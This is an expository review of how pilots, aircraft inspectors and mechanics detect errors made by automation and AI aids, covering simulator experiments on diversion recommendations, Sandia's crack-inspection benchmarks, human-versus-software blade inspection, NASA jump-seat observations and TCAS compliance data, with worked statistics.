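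In this simulator, the control column moved when the autopilot steered. With the autopilot on, the 13 pilots who had their hands on the column noticed the icing an average of 23 seconds sooner than the other seven. Two of the 13 waited until the stall, compared with six of the seven. But the pilots chose where to put their hands, and the more alert ones may have chosen to hold the column. Some newer aircraft have controls that do not move with the autopilot, so their pilots would not have this cue.

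On this evidence, hand-flying helps monitoring most when the pilot can feel a problem but not read it on a display. It helps less when an FMS route is missing a waypoint, because flying the wrong route by hand feels the same as flying the right one. Hand-flying is therefore not a general remedy for poor monitoring.

### An aid for choosing where to divert

Many proposed AI aids would give a kind of advice that autopilots and flight directors don't. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested such an aid for diversions with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Two were captains and the rest first officers, with a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each flew alone in a desktop simulation of an Airbus A320, with the aid on a tablet beside it.

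The AI aid was simulated. It scored each airport on preset criteria, such as remaining fuel, runway and weather, using weights that the researchers had tuned by hand. They argue that, with so many criteria, a pilot would find the result as hard to explain as a neural network's. They may be right about explainability, but the aid's errors were more regular than a trained model's might be, because it always left out anything that was not among its criteria, and the researchers had told the pilots so.

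They compared four versions, with eight pilots using each:

- The baseline showed the surrounding airports on a map and in a table, without advice, and only once an emergency had begun.
- The recommendation version ranked the airports in an emergency and marked up to three of them as recommended.
- The continuous version never recommended an airport but highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, in normal flight as well as in an emergency.
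- The combined version gave highlights in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

#### Two emergencies in which the aid made little difference

Every pilot flew the same three scenarios in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after departure from Geneva, and the aid recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. The researchers intended this as good advice to establish some trust, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose that airport.

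In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Europe. The aid recommended Casablanca, the closest airport. Four other pilots who had helped to design the scenarios said they would prefer Faro or Tenerife, so the researchers expected disagreement. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight in the baseline group. They considered the emergency urgent, and Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Without the baseline group, their choice could have been mistaken for obedience to the aid.

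#### The airport the aid should not have recommended

In the third scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before the aircraft was due to land there. The aid recommended Hanover, which is nearby and has good ground connections. But the aid did not consider traffic. Other flights to Hamburg would divert to Hanover too, and it was running out of capacity. The pilots could have thought of this themselves, and any who asked air traffic control were told about the shortage.

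Zhang and colleagues counted pilots who chose Hanover without considering the traffic as over-reliant. The risk ratio in the table is the share of over-reliant pilots in a group divided by the share in the baseline group. The last column gives the number of pilots who named traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover.

| Version | Chose Hanover | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | One-sided *p* | Named traffic |
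|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | – | – | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 6 (0.92–39.18) | 0.02 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous highlights | 4 of 8 | 4 (0.56–28.40) | 0.14 | 3 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 3 (0.39–23.07) | 0.28 | 5 of 8 |

The pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover, but with eight pilots in a group this estimate is very imprecise. The usual approximation for the confidence interval works on the logarithm of the risk ratio. If *a* of the eight pilots with an aid and *b* of the eight baseline pilots made the poor choice, then:

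95% interval = (a/b) × exp(±1.96 √(1/a − 1/8 + 1/b − 1/8))

With *a* = 6 and *b* = 1, the exponential term is about 6.5 in one direction and 1/6.5 in the other, which gives an interval from 0.92 to 39. Most of that uncertainty comes from the term 1/*b*, because the comparison depends on a single baseline pilot. The interval includes 1 (no effect) even though the *p*-value is below 0.05. This can happen in small groups because the interval is an approximation, while the *p*-value comes from Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly.

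If one more baseline pilot had chosen Hanover, the risk ratio would have fallen to 3 and the *p*-value would have risen to about 0.07. The result is also one of three comparisons, and its *p*-value narrowly misses the threshold of about 0.017 that applies under a common correction for multiple comparisons.

Avoiding Hanover also does not necessarily show that a pilot noticed the traffic. Two baseline pilots avoided it because Berlin was closer and did not give traffic as a reason, so they made a better choice than the aid's without catching its omission. Five baseline pilots named the traffic, compared with two who had recommendations (one-sided *p* ≈ 0.16). By this measure, the combined version did as well as the baseline.

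There are still good reasons to think the recommendation influenced the pilots. The two pilots in the recommendation group who thought of the traffic were among the three who had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. One pilot who used the combined version described the temptation as "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". Pilots who asked for their company's preference heard that Hanover, Berlin and Düsseldorf were all acceptable. This may have made Hanover more attractive to everyone, but the baseline pilots could ask the same question and only one of them went there.

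The highlights also influenced the pilots. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, and the aid marked this in red. Baseline pilots who commented on the wet runway said it didn't matter. Many of the pilots who saw the red mark also thought the runway was fine, but found the mark hard to ignore. An aid can therefore steer a choice without recommending anything, by highlighting one airport's minor faults and leaving out another's serious one.

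Based on this experiment, a plausible recommendation probably makes pilots less likely to consider what the aid has left out, but the factor of six does not reliably predict how often this happens. The result concerns error detection, not safety. A real crew that chose Hanover would probably hear about the congestion when it spoke to air traffic control, but it would lose time and fuel.

#### Decision time

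The aid's effect on speed depended on how the pilots used it. After the engine failure, pilots decided faster than at baseline with all three versions that gave advice or highlights, by an average of 85 seconds with recommendations alone, 99 with continuous highlights and 119 with both. The saving from recommendations alone is less certain, because its interval ran from 4 seconds slower to 174 seconds faster. In the Hamburg scenario, where nobody was in a hurry, the versions did not differ significantly.

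In the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, although the interval for this difference also just included zero. At least six of the eight pilots with the combined version had a destination in mind before the recommendation appeared and used the recommendation to confirm it, compared with two in the recommendation-only group. The others in that group tended to start with the aid's first choice and look for problems with it, which took time.

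Forming a plan first is closer to an independent check, since the pilot can compare two answers instead of looking for faults in one. The check was not fully independent here, because the highlights that helped the pilots prepare came from the same aid. Preparation also didn't help much in the Hamburg scenario. The pilots had mostly planned for emergencies that required a quick landing, but the closure called for a convenient airport near the destination.

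### What simulators can and cannot show

In a simulator, researchers can give many pilots the same error and choose which aid each group gets. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the aid. They can't do this on ordinary flights, where each crew meets different errors.

Simulator experiments don't reliably show how often pilots miss errors in service. The first officers in NASA's experiment faced three or four challenges in every descent, whereas an airline pilot may fly many descents without meeting anything similar. Pilots also expect trouble in a simulator because airlines test them there. Hiding the purpose of the experiment reduces this expectation but probably doesn't remove it. Pilots may therefore be more alert in an experiment and catch errors that they would miss at the end of a routine day.

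Other features of simulator experiments can make pilots perform worse than they would in service. Van den Eijkel's pilots flew an unfamiliar cockpit, and NASA's captain was deliberately more passive than a normal one. Zhang's pilots worked alone and without some of their usual tools. The experiment can't show whether a second pilot would more likely have thought of the traffic at Hanover or agreed with the same recommendation.

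Small groups leave wide uncertainty even when every pilot catches the error. If all eight pilots do, the true miss rate for similar pilots could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. With 20 pilots, it could be as high as 14%. Aviation safety often depends on much lower rates, which experiments of this size cannot confirm.

None of these experiments used a model trained on data. SafeTeam has taken such a model, which warns of unstable approaches, into simulator trials. Similar trials could test whether pilots recognise the model's false warnings as well as they recognise errors in familiar automation. The errors would need to come from the model itself, because researchers who invented them might choose mistakes that are easier to recognise than the ones the model makes.

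Rare failures are the hardest to reproduce. If an FMS made a certain error once in 1,000 descents, and each simulated descent took half an hour, a pilot would need about 500 hours in the simulator to encounter it once. Researchers therefore have to make failures more common than they are in real flights, which removes much of the long, uneventful experience that leads pilots to stop checking.

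## Inspection and diagnosis experiments

A pilot can check a route against the clearance, but an inspector looking for cracks usually has only the part. To judge what an AI aid adds to inspection, researchers first need to know how much inspectors find without one. Sandia National Laboratories measured this for the FAA in early 1995, with 12 working inspectors from four American airlines (*Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections*, FAA, 1996).

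### What twelve inspectors found

Each inspector spent two days on ten tasks, most of them on a retired Boeing 737. They had a flashlight, mirrors and magnifiers, and they worked from job cards, the written instructions that airlines issue for each task. They put a sticker on everything they would report, while Sandia's observers filmed them.

In one task, inspectors looked for cracks in metal panels that imitated riveted joints in a 737's fuselage. The panels had 117 cracks long enough to show beyond the rivet heads. Inspectors found between 22 and 77 of them, with an average of 54 (46%). One inspector's count was low because they marked rivets instead of individual cracks, but excluding that inspector raises the average only to 48%.

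The inspectors also marked between 2 and 40 of the 382 places without cracks, about 3% on average. They often said they would ask for an eddy-current test at a doubtful spot. This test uses a coil to detect how a crack disturbs electric currents in the metal. So many of these false alarms would have led to another test rather than an unnecessary repair.

Two inspectors found almost the same number of cracks, 73 and 69, but the first raised 40 false alarms and the second only 2. The second was better at telling cracks from scratches. An inspector who was only more reluctant to report cracks would also have missed many more of them.

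On the aircraft itself, 11 of the inspectors examined 98 tie clips, small brackets in the fuselage roof. Eddy-current tests had confirmed cracks in 24 of them. The inspectors found between 12 and 21 of these, 70% on average, and raised an average of three false alarms each. The inspector who had done worst on the panels found 19, with one false alarm. The FAA suggests that the cracks in the panels didn't look the way this inspector expected a crack to look. An airline that tests its inspectors on one kind of part should therefore be careful about assuming they will do as well on another.

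Some misses on the aircraft are harder to interpret. All 12 inspectors reported a fuselage frame that had broken in two, but only three reported a clearly visible 0.7-inch crack about five inches above the break. At least one inspector deliberately moved on, remarking that the whole frame would need repair anyway. That is reasonable if the mechanics replace the whole area, but the crack may stay in the aircraft if they repair only the break.

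The trial did not measure safety. The FAA points out that many of the cracks were shorter than the assumed minimum detectable length that manufacturers and airlines use to set inspection intervals.

### Reading a probability-of-detection curve

A probability-of-detection curve shows the chance that an inspection finds a defect of a given size. Maintenance planners use them to schedule inspections often enough to find a crack before it becomes dangerous.

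Sandia's analysts fitted a curve to each inspector's hits and misses on the panels, using a method based on the bell curve. A common version uses the logarithm of the crack's length, *a*:

P(detection) = Φ((ln a − ln a₅₀)/σ)

Here a₅₀ is the length that the inspector finds half the time, and σ describes how gradually detection improves as cracks get longer. Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Because Φ(1.28) is about 90%, the length found 90% of the time, a₉₀, gives σ:

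σ = ln(a₉₀/a₅₀)/1.28

For one of the better inspectors, the FAA gives an a₅₀ of 0.10 inches and an a₉₀ of 0.17 inches, so σ is about 0.41. This inspector's chance of finding a 0.15-inch crack (just under 4 millimetres) is therefore Φ(0.98), or 84%. The weakest inspector had an a₅₀ of 0.30 inches and an a₉₀ of 0.91 inches, which gives a 21% chance of finding the same crack.

The other 11 inspectors reached 90% detection at crack lengths between 0.16 and 0.36 inches. In an earlier trial with the same kind of panels, a typical eddy-current inspection reached 90% at about 0.10 inches. A planner who used the eddy-current figure to schedule visual inspections would expect inspectors to find cracks that many of them would miss.

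Each curve also applies only to the task that produced it. On the panels, the inspectors' combined results gave an a₅₀ of 0.13 inches (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.14). For the less obvious cracks across the aircraft, the estimate was 4.5 inches (2 to 72). Length predicted detection poorly there, because a short crack on a clean, open surface can be easier to find than a long one behind a bundle of wires. Developers who publish a curve for crack-detection software therefore need to name the structure and the viewing conditions.

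### Finding a crack and recognising it

An inspector can miss a crack by never noticing it or by noticing it and deciding it is only a scratch. Sandia's analysts used the films of the panel task to tell these two errors apart. If an inspector stopped at a rivet and moved their head or flashlight for a better view, the analysts assumed the inspector had seen something and was deciding what it was.

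The films were usable for 11 inspectors, who noticed only 44% to 69% of the defects. Most were much better at judging the defects they noticed. Eight of the 11 correctly reported at least 77% of these, and three of those eight reported all of them. However, the weakest inspector on the panels noticed about half of the defects and dismissed more than half of those.

A second experiment supports the view that search is the harder part. It tested a flashlight lens that spreads light more evenly with 24 maintenance workers, half of them qualified inspectors. The inspectors found 50% of the cracks and the others found 45%, a small but statistically significant difference. Their false-alarm rates were 6% and 5%, respectively. Neither the lens nor brighter lighting made a significant difference. Workers who scored worse on a test of peripheral vision, which people use in visual search, tended to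 find fewer cracks.

Image software that marks suspicious places takes over part of the search, so it could help where inspectors lose the most cracks. Suppose an inspector working alone notices a share *s* of the cracks and recognises a share *h* of those. The software marks a share *d*. If the inspector looks only at the marks, and recognises marked cracks as well as any others, the aid helps when:

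d × h > s × h, so d > s

The inspector's skill at recognising cracks cancels out. If *s* is 50%, roughly its value on the panels, software that marks 70% of the cracks helps even an inspector who stops searching unmarked areas, but software that marks 40% makes that inspector perform worse than with no software.

An inspector who also searches the unmarked areas gains more. With an *h* of 90%, the inspector finds 45% of the cracks alone, 63% by looking only at the better software's marks, and about 77% by also searching the rest as carefully as before. The 77% figure assumes that the cracks the software misses are no harder for the inspector to notice. The software helps poor searchers most. An inspector who already notices 90% of the cracks has much more to lose by looking only at its marks.

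### Expected and rare defects

Inspectors could miss rare defects more often for two reasons. First, they need stronger evidence to believe that a defect is real. Under the signal-detection rule for the best criterion, an inspector should require evidence 111 times as strong before reporting a crack if the share of cracked parts falls from one in ten to one in a thousand and the consequences of errors stay the same. Second, a long search without success tempts inspectors to stop sooner. The FAA's review of earlier research, mainly from laboratories and factories, concludes that people detect a target more often when they expect one.

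Sandia's trial gives some evidence that expectation affects what trained aircraft inspectors find. One pair of matching cracks, on the left and right of the aircraft, was in an area most of the inspectors described as typically cracked, and 11 of the 12 found both. In several such areas, inspectors predicted the cracks before they looked. But the cracks were also obvious once an inspector looked in the right place, so expectation may not explain the whole result.

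Expecting one defect can also distract inspectors from others. One inspector was so intent on finding a crack known from past experience that they fetched a magnifying glass and missed a clearly visible 1.5-inch crack three inches above the spot. A mark from image software might similarly lead an inspector to neglect the surrounding metal.

The trial did not test how the rarity of defects affects detection. About a quarter of the tie clips had cracks, probably far more than an inspector would meet on an ordinary shift. The nearest evidence comes from the first six inspectors, who began with a large panel that had few cracks. They worked very slowly, apparently unsure what they were looking for, and tended to speed up after they saw the first large crack on the smaller panels. Having few defects to find made these inspectors slower rather than careless, but they knew that observers were filming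 them, and the task lasted less than two hours. It is therefore plausible that trained aircraft inspectors are more likely to miss defects when defects are rare, but Sandia's results can't show how much more likely.

A direct test would take a long time, as would one for rare FMS errors. If one part in a thousand is cracked and each part takes 15 seconds to inspect, each participant would need 125 hours to inspect about 30 cracked parts.

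Inspectors also seldom learn on the job which rare defects they have missed. *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability* reports a trial of a training tool that showed inspectors their hits, misses and false alarms after each image. Feedback quickly improved detection, but the trial included only nine inspectors, all on a course.

### People and software on the same engine blades

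Aust and Pons compared people with three machines in *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* (2022). All 50 participants worked in engine maintenance, but only 18 were inspectors who did visual inspections every day. The others were engineers and assembly operators with some inspection experience.

The participants looked for damage on compressor blades in photographs of blades removed from engines, in borescope pictures from inside assembled engines, and on blades they could hold. The three machines were rule-based automation that compared a blade's outline with that of an undamaged one, a commercial prototype that used machine learning, and a 3D scanner that measured the blade's shape with patterns of light. All the results concern error detection and inspection time.

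| Inspection | People's accuracy | Machine's accuracy | Machine's misses | Machine's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of removed blades | 76.2% | 48.8% (rule-based software) | 57.8% of damaged blades | 27.8% of sound blades |
| Borescope pictures | 63.8% | 47.4% (machine learning) | Every bend, and many nicks and dents | About half the people's rate |
| Blades in the hand | 84.0% | 100% (3D scanner) | None | None reported |

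Accuracy here is the share of all decisions that were correct, a measure that can be misleading when most blades are damaged. The rule-based software's results imply that about 78% of the photographs showed damage, so a machine that marked every blade as damaged would have scored about 78%, slightly better than the people. Misses and false alarms therefore need separate figures.

People missed fewer defects overall than the software but raised more false alarms with both the photographs and the borescope pictures, so part of their advantage may come from a greater willingness to report damage. That willingness can't explain the whole advantage, because the rule-based software was only slightly more likely to mark a damaged blade than a sound one.

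People and software also missed different kinds of damage. The rule-based software found every curled blade tip, while the people missed 11% of them. But the software was designed to find damage along the edges, so it often missed dents on the flat of the blade that people could see. Together, they could find more damage than either alone. Aust and Pons did not test this, because their participants worked without seeing the software's marks.

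Both programs and the scanner gave the same result every time they examined the same blade, while people agreed with their own earlier answers 82.5% of the time. Consistency is useful for keeping records, but running the software again on the same picture won't reveal a dent it missed the first time, whereas a person who looks again might find it.

The scanner's perfect score comes from only 26 blades. Even if all 26 had been damaged, the true miss rate could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Aust and Pons did not test the scanner on blades with deposits on their edges, a common cause of false alarms in human inspection. The scanner needed about 55 seconds for each blade, compared with 22 for a person, and setup can take up to four times as long as the scan. It can't replace a borescope, because it can only scan blades that have been removed from the engine.

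Drury and Sinclair (1983), whose experiment Aust and Pons describe, compared human inspectors with an inspection machine on small steel cylinders for bearings. The machine found most faults but was inconsistent in deciding which ones were acceptable, and the inspectors did better overall. This suggests having the machine search for faults and people decide whether to accept them. The inspectors also had difficulty with nicks and dents. About 57% found them, but a quarter of those then accepted the part, so only 43% made the right decision.

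#### Newer software

The software in the 2022 comparison is a poor guide to what newer models can find, but developers' figures for newer models are hard to compare with its results. Turbomachinery Magazine (2024) reported that a borescope aid from GE Aerospace and Waygate Technologies had increased recall, the share of defects that the model finds, by 33.6% over an earlier model. The increase alone does not show how many defects the aid still misses, because the new model would find 67% of defects if the earlier one found 50%, but 94% if the earlier one found 70%. The company's statement that inspectors will find more defects with the aid is an expectation rather than a measured result.

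A tool's measured accuracy also depends on the reference it is compared with. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne AI tools power safer, faster aerospace inspections* describes a machine-learning tool that marks suspicious areas in ultrasonic scans of aerospace parts. Its developers confirmed its accuracy against scans that expert inspectors had already reviewed. If both the inspectors and the tool missed a defect, the tool's answer would count as correct. Testing on parts with planted defects, like those at Sandia, avoids this problem.

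### Inspectors working with an aid that can be wrong

Testing a person and a model separately can't show whether the person will notice when the model is wrong. The experiment needs inspectors who see the model's output, including missed defects and false marks, and a comparison group who work without it. There is little direct evidence of this kind on aircraft mechanics and inspectors. Research is also limited in manufacturing, where *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023) notes that little work describes how to include people in AI-based visual inspection.

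Experiments from other trades can fill only part of this gap. In a manufacturing experiment by Mital and colleagues, summarised by Aust and Pons, people measured parts either with a calliper or with the help of a coordinate measuring machine, which finds a part's dimensions by touching it with a probe. The people with the machine were faster and made fewer errors. This shows that a person with a machine can outperform a person with a hand tool, but measuring is more clear-cut than searching for damage, and the result doesn't show whether people would catch the machine's mistakes.

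A hangar trial would need to be fairly large or carefully designed, because inspectors differ so much. In Sandia's trial, the median crack length for 90% detection was 0.258 inches. The FAA calculated that a second group of 12 inspectors would need a median below 0.188 inches to count as better, at 90% confidence. An aid that improved detection by less than that could appear to have no benefit in a comparison of two such groups. Having each inspector work both with and without the aid, on different parts, would remove much of this variation. The flashlight experiment used this design.

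Experiments also need to report results separately for defects the aid marked, defects it missed and marks where there was no defect. An aid could raise the overall detection rate while inspectors became worse at finding the defects it missed. An airline that saw only the overall rate might then reduce other inspections that had been catching those defects.

### Diagnosis aids

Once someone knows that something is wrong, a mechanic diagnoses the fault by listing possible causes and testing them until one explains it. There is also little direct evidence on how well mechanics do this with AI aids, including assistants built on language models. Even a large review like Pavlyuk and Alomar's is little help, because they excluded papers that focused on the behaviour of maintenance engineers.

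The inspection results suggest that an assistant could help when its suggestions include the real cause of a fault, and could do harm when they leave it out. Suppose the pressure in a hydraulic system reads low, and an assistant suggests a worn pump or a leaking valve. The mechanic can test both, just as an inspector can examine each mark on an image. But if the real cause is a damaged sensor wire that the assistant left out, the mechanic has to think of it unaided. Pilots had the same difficulty in the Hamburg diversion experiment, when a simulated AI aid recommended an airport without considering the traffic.

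A fair test would plant a fault for which the assistant gives a plausible wrong answer, such as blaming the pump when a wire is faulty, then record whether the mechanic tests the wire before replacing the pump. Replacing a working pump mostly wastes time and money. Releasing the aircraft with the original fault is more serious, so researchers should count the two outcomes separately.

Mechanics have one advantage over inspectors. If they replace a pump and the pressure still reads low, they know the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, whereas an inspector who passes a cracked blade gets no such signal. Mechanics lose this advantage when a fault is intermittent. A damaged wire may make contact again when the mechanic moves it to reach the pump, so the system passes its test, and the fault returns when vibration in flight breaks the contact.

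## Observation of airline flights

Cockpit experiments can show why pilots miss an error, but not how often they miss one on an ordinary flight. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a NASA study, reported on 60 normal airline flights that Berman, an airline pilot, watched from a spare seat in the cockpit. The study measured error detection, not safety, on aircraft with rule-based automation.

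### Sixty flights from the jump seat

Berman observed flights at three airlines, two American and one foreign, on six types of aircraft between 2005 and 2008. He studied each airline's procedures beforehand and tried to note every departure from them, however minor. He also noted whether anyone corrected each one and whether it affected the flight. Dismukes and Berman called these departures "deviations" because some were sensible and others were hard to avoid.

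Berman recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, ranging from 1 to 38. Of these, 391 involved monitoring, 194 involved checklists, and 314 involved "primary procedures", the work of operating the aircraft, which monitoring and checklists are meant to protect. Someone trapped or at least discussed only 161 of the deviations (18%).

The rate varied enormously with the type of deviation:

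| Deviation | Number | Trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the autopilot panel | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Setting of aircraft systems | 62 | 32 (52%) |
| Use of the FMS | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Late or omitted callout | 211 | 12 (6%) |
| Planning for contingencies | 57 | 3 (5%) |
| Omitted verification | 113 | 1 (1%) |

A wrong entry on the autopilot panel, where pilots select a heading, speed or altitude, is fairly easy to notice because the aircraft soon turns or climbs the wrong way. An omitted verification produces no visible sign, and in most cases the unchecked setting is correct. One captain, distracted by conversation, did not verify a new altitude, but the first officer had set it correctly. The 1% therefore doesn't mean that crews let 112 wrong settings through.

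Sometimes, however, the setting was wrong. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a first officer who swapped the digits of a heading while the captain was taxiing onto the runway. The captain did not verify the heading, and Berman spoke up to prevent a possible traffic conflict after take-off.

The figures for the FMS and the autopilot panel are the most relevant to how well people check a machine. Across the two, 30 of 58 deviations (52%) were trapped. But these deviations were mistakes in how pilots used the automation, so the study doesn't show how often crews would notice a wrong output from a system they had used correctly.

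The two pilots trapped 129 deviations, or 14% of the total, slightly less than the overall trapping rate of 18%. Air traffic controllers trapped 17, Berman trapped 11, and flight attendants and aircraft systems trapped the other four.

#### Captains and first officers

Captains acting as pilot monitoring trapped 27.9% of the deviations first officers made while flying, but first officers in the same role trapped only 12.1% of the captains' deviations. Berman couldn't tell from the jump seat whether a first officer had missed a deviation or had noticed it and kept quiet.

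Both explanations are plausible. In simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite, first officers tended to hint at an error where captains gave a command, and they were less likely to challenge a captain when the error would embarrass the captain. When pilots of either rank stayed silent, their most common explanation was that the error was too minor to mention, followed by not having noticed it. A clearer display might help first officers notice errors, but it won't get them to mention the ones they already see.

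Familiarity between the pilots also seemed to matter. Crews on their first day together made 7.8 deviations in primary procedures per flight, against 4.4 for other crews. Crews that made more deviations before take-off also tended to make more afterwards (correlation 0.54). Differences between flights may explain part of this correlation, but it suggests that lapses cluster in certain crews. If so, several safeguards are more likely to fail on the same flight than their average failure rates imply.

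### How much the deviations mattered

An airline flight offers so many opportunities for deviations that fifteen per flight is a low rate. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses. Crews made an average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight, which would be about 1.6% of those items. Since a pilot can deviate on each item in several ways, such as using the wrong words or not looking, Dismukes and Berman concluded that the rate per opportunity was probably well below 1%.

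That average includes some checks that fail often. The pilot monitoring is supposed to announce when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, and Dismukes and Berman estimated that pilots missed this callout about a third of the time. They counted it as missed if the pilot spoke only after an automatic chime. The chime depends on the altitude set in the automation, so a pilot who waits for it isn't checking independently. If the setting is wrong, the chime may not sound when the crew needs it.

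Some late callouts were justified. If a controller calls just as a callout is due, the pilot monitoring should listen to the controller first. Other late callouts probably came from lapses of attention or from habits that had spread among an airline's pilots. Berman seldom knew which, because he did not discuss the deviations with the crews.

Dismukes and Berman examined the consequences of deviations on 31 of the flights. Of 518 deviations, 460 (89%) had no discernible effect beyond weakening safeguards. Another 12 led to further errors, and 44 (8.5%), or about 1.4 per flight, put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system set incorrectly. The 89% figure is weak evidence of how well the omitted checks would have worked, because a check makes no difference when there is no error to catch. For example, when a pilot missed the altitude callout, the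 autopilot usually levelled off at the right altitude because someone had already set it correctly.

The approaches gave more cause for concern. Eleven of the 60 were unstable at some point, and eight crews continued below the height at which their airline required them to abandon the approach. All eight stabilised the aircraft before touchdown, but one did so only 200 feet above the ground and landed too far along the runway. Five had stabilised by 500 feet, which led Dismukes and Berman to ask whether a 1,000-foot limit is realistic. An airline may reasonably allow small departures from such a limit, but it should specify which ones. Otherwise, a pilot monitoring who speaks up has to guess whether the airline wants the limit enforced.

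### Why trapping rates differ

Two other studies found much higher trapping rates. Klinect, Wilhelm and Helmreich reported in 1999 that crews trapped 36% of the errors recorded in line operations safety audits, in which observers watch normal flights. Thomas and Petrilli reported in 2006 that crews in a simulator detected and actively managed 63% of errors.

The difference from the earlier audits comes partly from what the observers counted. Klinect and colleagues recorded an average of 1.84 errors per flight over 314 flights, while Berman recorded 15 deviations per flight. Multiplying by the trapping rates gives about 0.7 trapped errors per flight in their study and 2.7 in his. Berman saw more trapping per flight but reported a lower rate because he also recorded many small deviations that nobody corrected. His rate for primary procedures alone was 35%, close to theirs, although the two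 studies counted different errors.

Pilots also expect trouble in a simulator, and Dismukes and Berman point out that simulations don't fully reproduce the pressures and opportunities for error of airline operations. An average of 18%, 36% and 63% would therefore not describe any real group of crews or errors. An airline that wants to know whether its own crews are improving should count the same kinds of error in the same way each time.

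#### Errors the observer did not see

All observed rates also leave out errors that neither the crew nor the observer notices. Suppose a crew makes 100 errors and traps 18. The observer notices all 18, because the pilots talk about them, but only half of the other 82. The observer would record 18 trapped errors out of 59, a rate of 31% instead of 18%. An observer may also overlook errors that a pilot corrects quickly and silently, which would lower the observed rate.

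Berman was sometimes too busy taking notes to see everything, and he judged where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads. A second observer would have made it possible to estimate how much he missed. If one observer records 60 errors, another records 50, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is:

60 × 50/40 = 75

Between them, the observers saw 70 errors, so about five were missed by both. The true total is higher if the observers tend to miss the same errors. Only one observer could go on each flight, so Dismukes and Berman could not measure reliability this way.

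An observer may also change how crews behave. Captains flew 37 of the 60 flights, and some may have chosen to fly because they knew someone would be watching. Crews may also follow procedures more carefully than usual when they know they are being watched.

### Following collision-avoidance instructions

Radar data avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on what an observer notices and give the crew no reason to behave differently. Analysts have used radar data to study how pilots respond to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is rule-based automation.

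TCAS exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates whether one is on course to come too close. It first gives a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that their instructions don't conflict.

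EATMP's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2002), a European air traffic safety leaflet, advises pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, but to fly a resolution advisory as accurately as possible and tell the controller. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, adds that a crew about to land should go around if the resolution advisory is to climb. Stopping to verify the instruction can be more dangerous than obeying it, because the pilots have only seconds and TCAS may have detected an aircraft they can't see. In the 2002 Überlingen collision, one crew followed the controller instead of TCAS.

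A crew should give priority to a stall or ground-proximity warning over a collision-avoidance instruction. American crews may also decline an instruction if they believe it would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. However, pilots who are confident they see the other aircraft may be looking at the wrong one.

#### Two scores for the same flights

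Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They found 1,176 initial instructions that lasted at least eight seconds, and could score nearly 90% of them. They used two methods, both based on the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the instruction:

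| Response | Strict method | Method allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

The gap between 34% and 1% is mostly a matter of timing. The standard for pilots is to begin responding within five seconds and then accelerate at a quarter of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. If the vertical speed has to change by Δv, the time needed is:

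t = 5 seconds + Δv/(0.25*g*)

An aircraft in level flight therefore needs 8.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. One climbing at 2,100 feet per minute needs about 9.3 seconds to level off. At eight seconds, it is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, so the strict method can score this as an opposite response even though the pilot is following the standard exactly. The second method counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction.

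The second method therefore measures what pilots tried to do more fairly, while the strict one shows whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, an earlier article by the same analysts, Drozdowski and Michalski, gave the 38% as its main result, which on its own makes crews look more defiant than they were.

Pilots followed only 30% of instructions to climb and 34% of instructions to descend, and they made no measurable response to almost a quarter of each. Airline crews followed 59% of all instructions, compared with 40% for business-jet crews. If weak and excessive responses also count, 93% of airline crews moved in the right direction, but 7% still did not.

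In the closest encounters, crews who followed an instruction to descend passed the other aircraft with an average of 407 feet of vertical separation, compared with 60 feet for crews who did the opposite. This is the nearest the study comes to measuring safety, but the first average comes from only four cases and the second from two. When the instruction was to level off while climbing, crews who did the opposite had more separation. Michalski and Drozdowski attribute this mainly to pilots who levelled off late but still well before the aircraft passed each other.

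#### Reasons for not following

Radar records an aircraft's movements but not the crew's reasons for them. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. The main reason pilots gave for not following a collision-avoidance instruction, cited in 45% of cases, was that the crew had seen the other aircraft. Some of these decisions may have been justified, but it's impossible to tell from the survey whether the pilots had identified the right aircraft.

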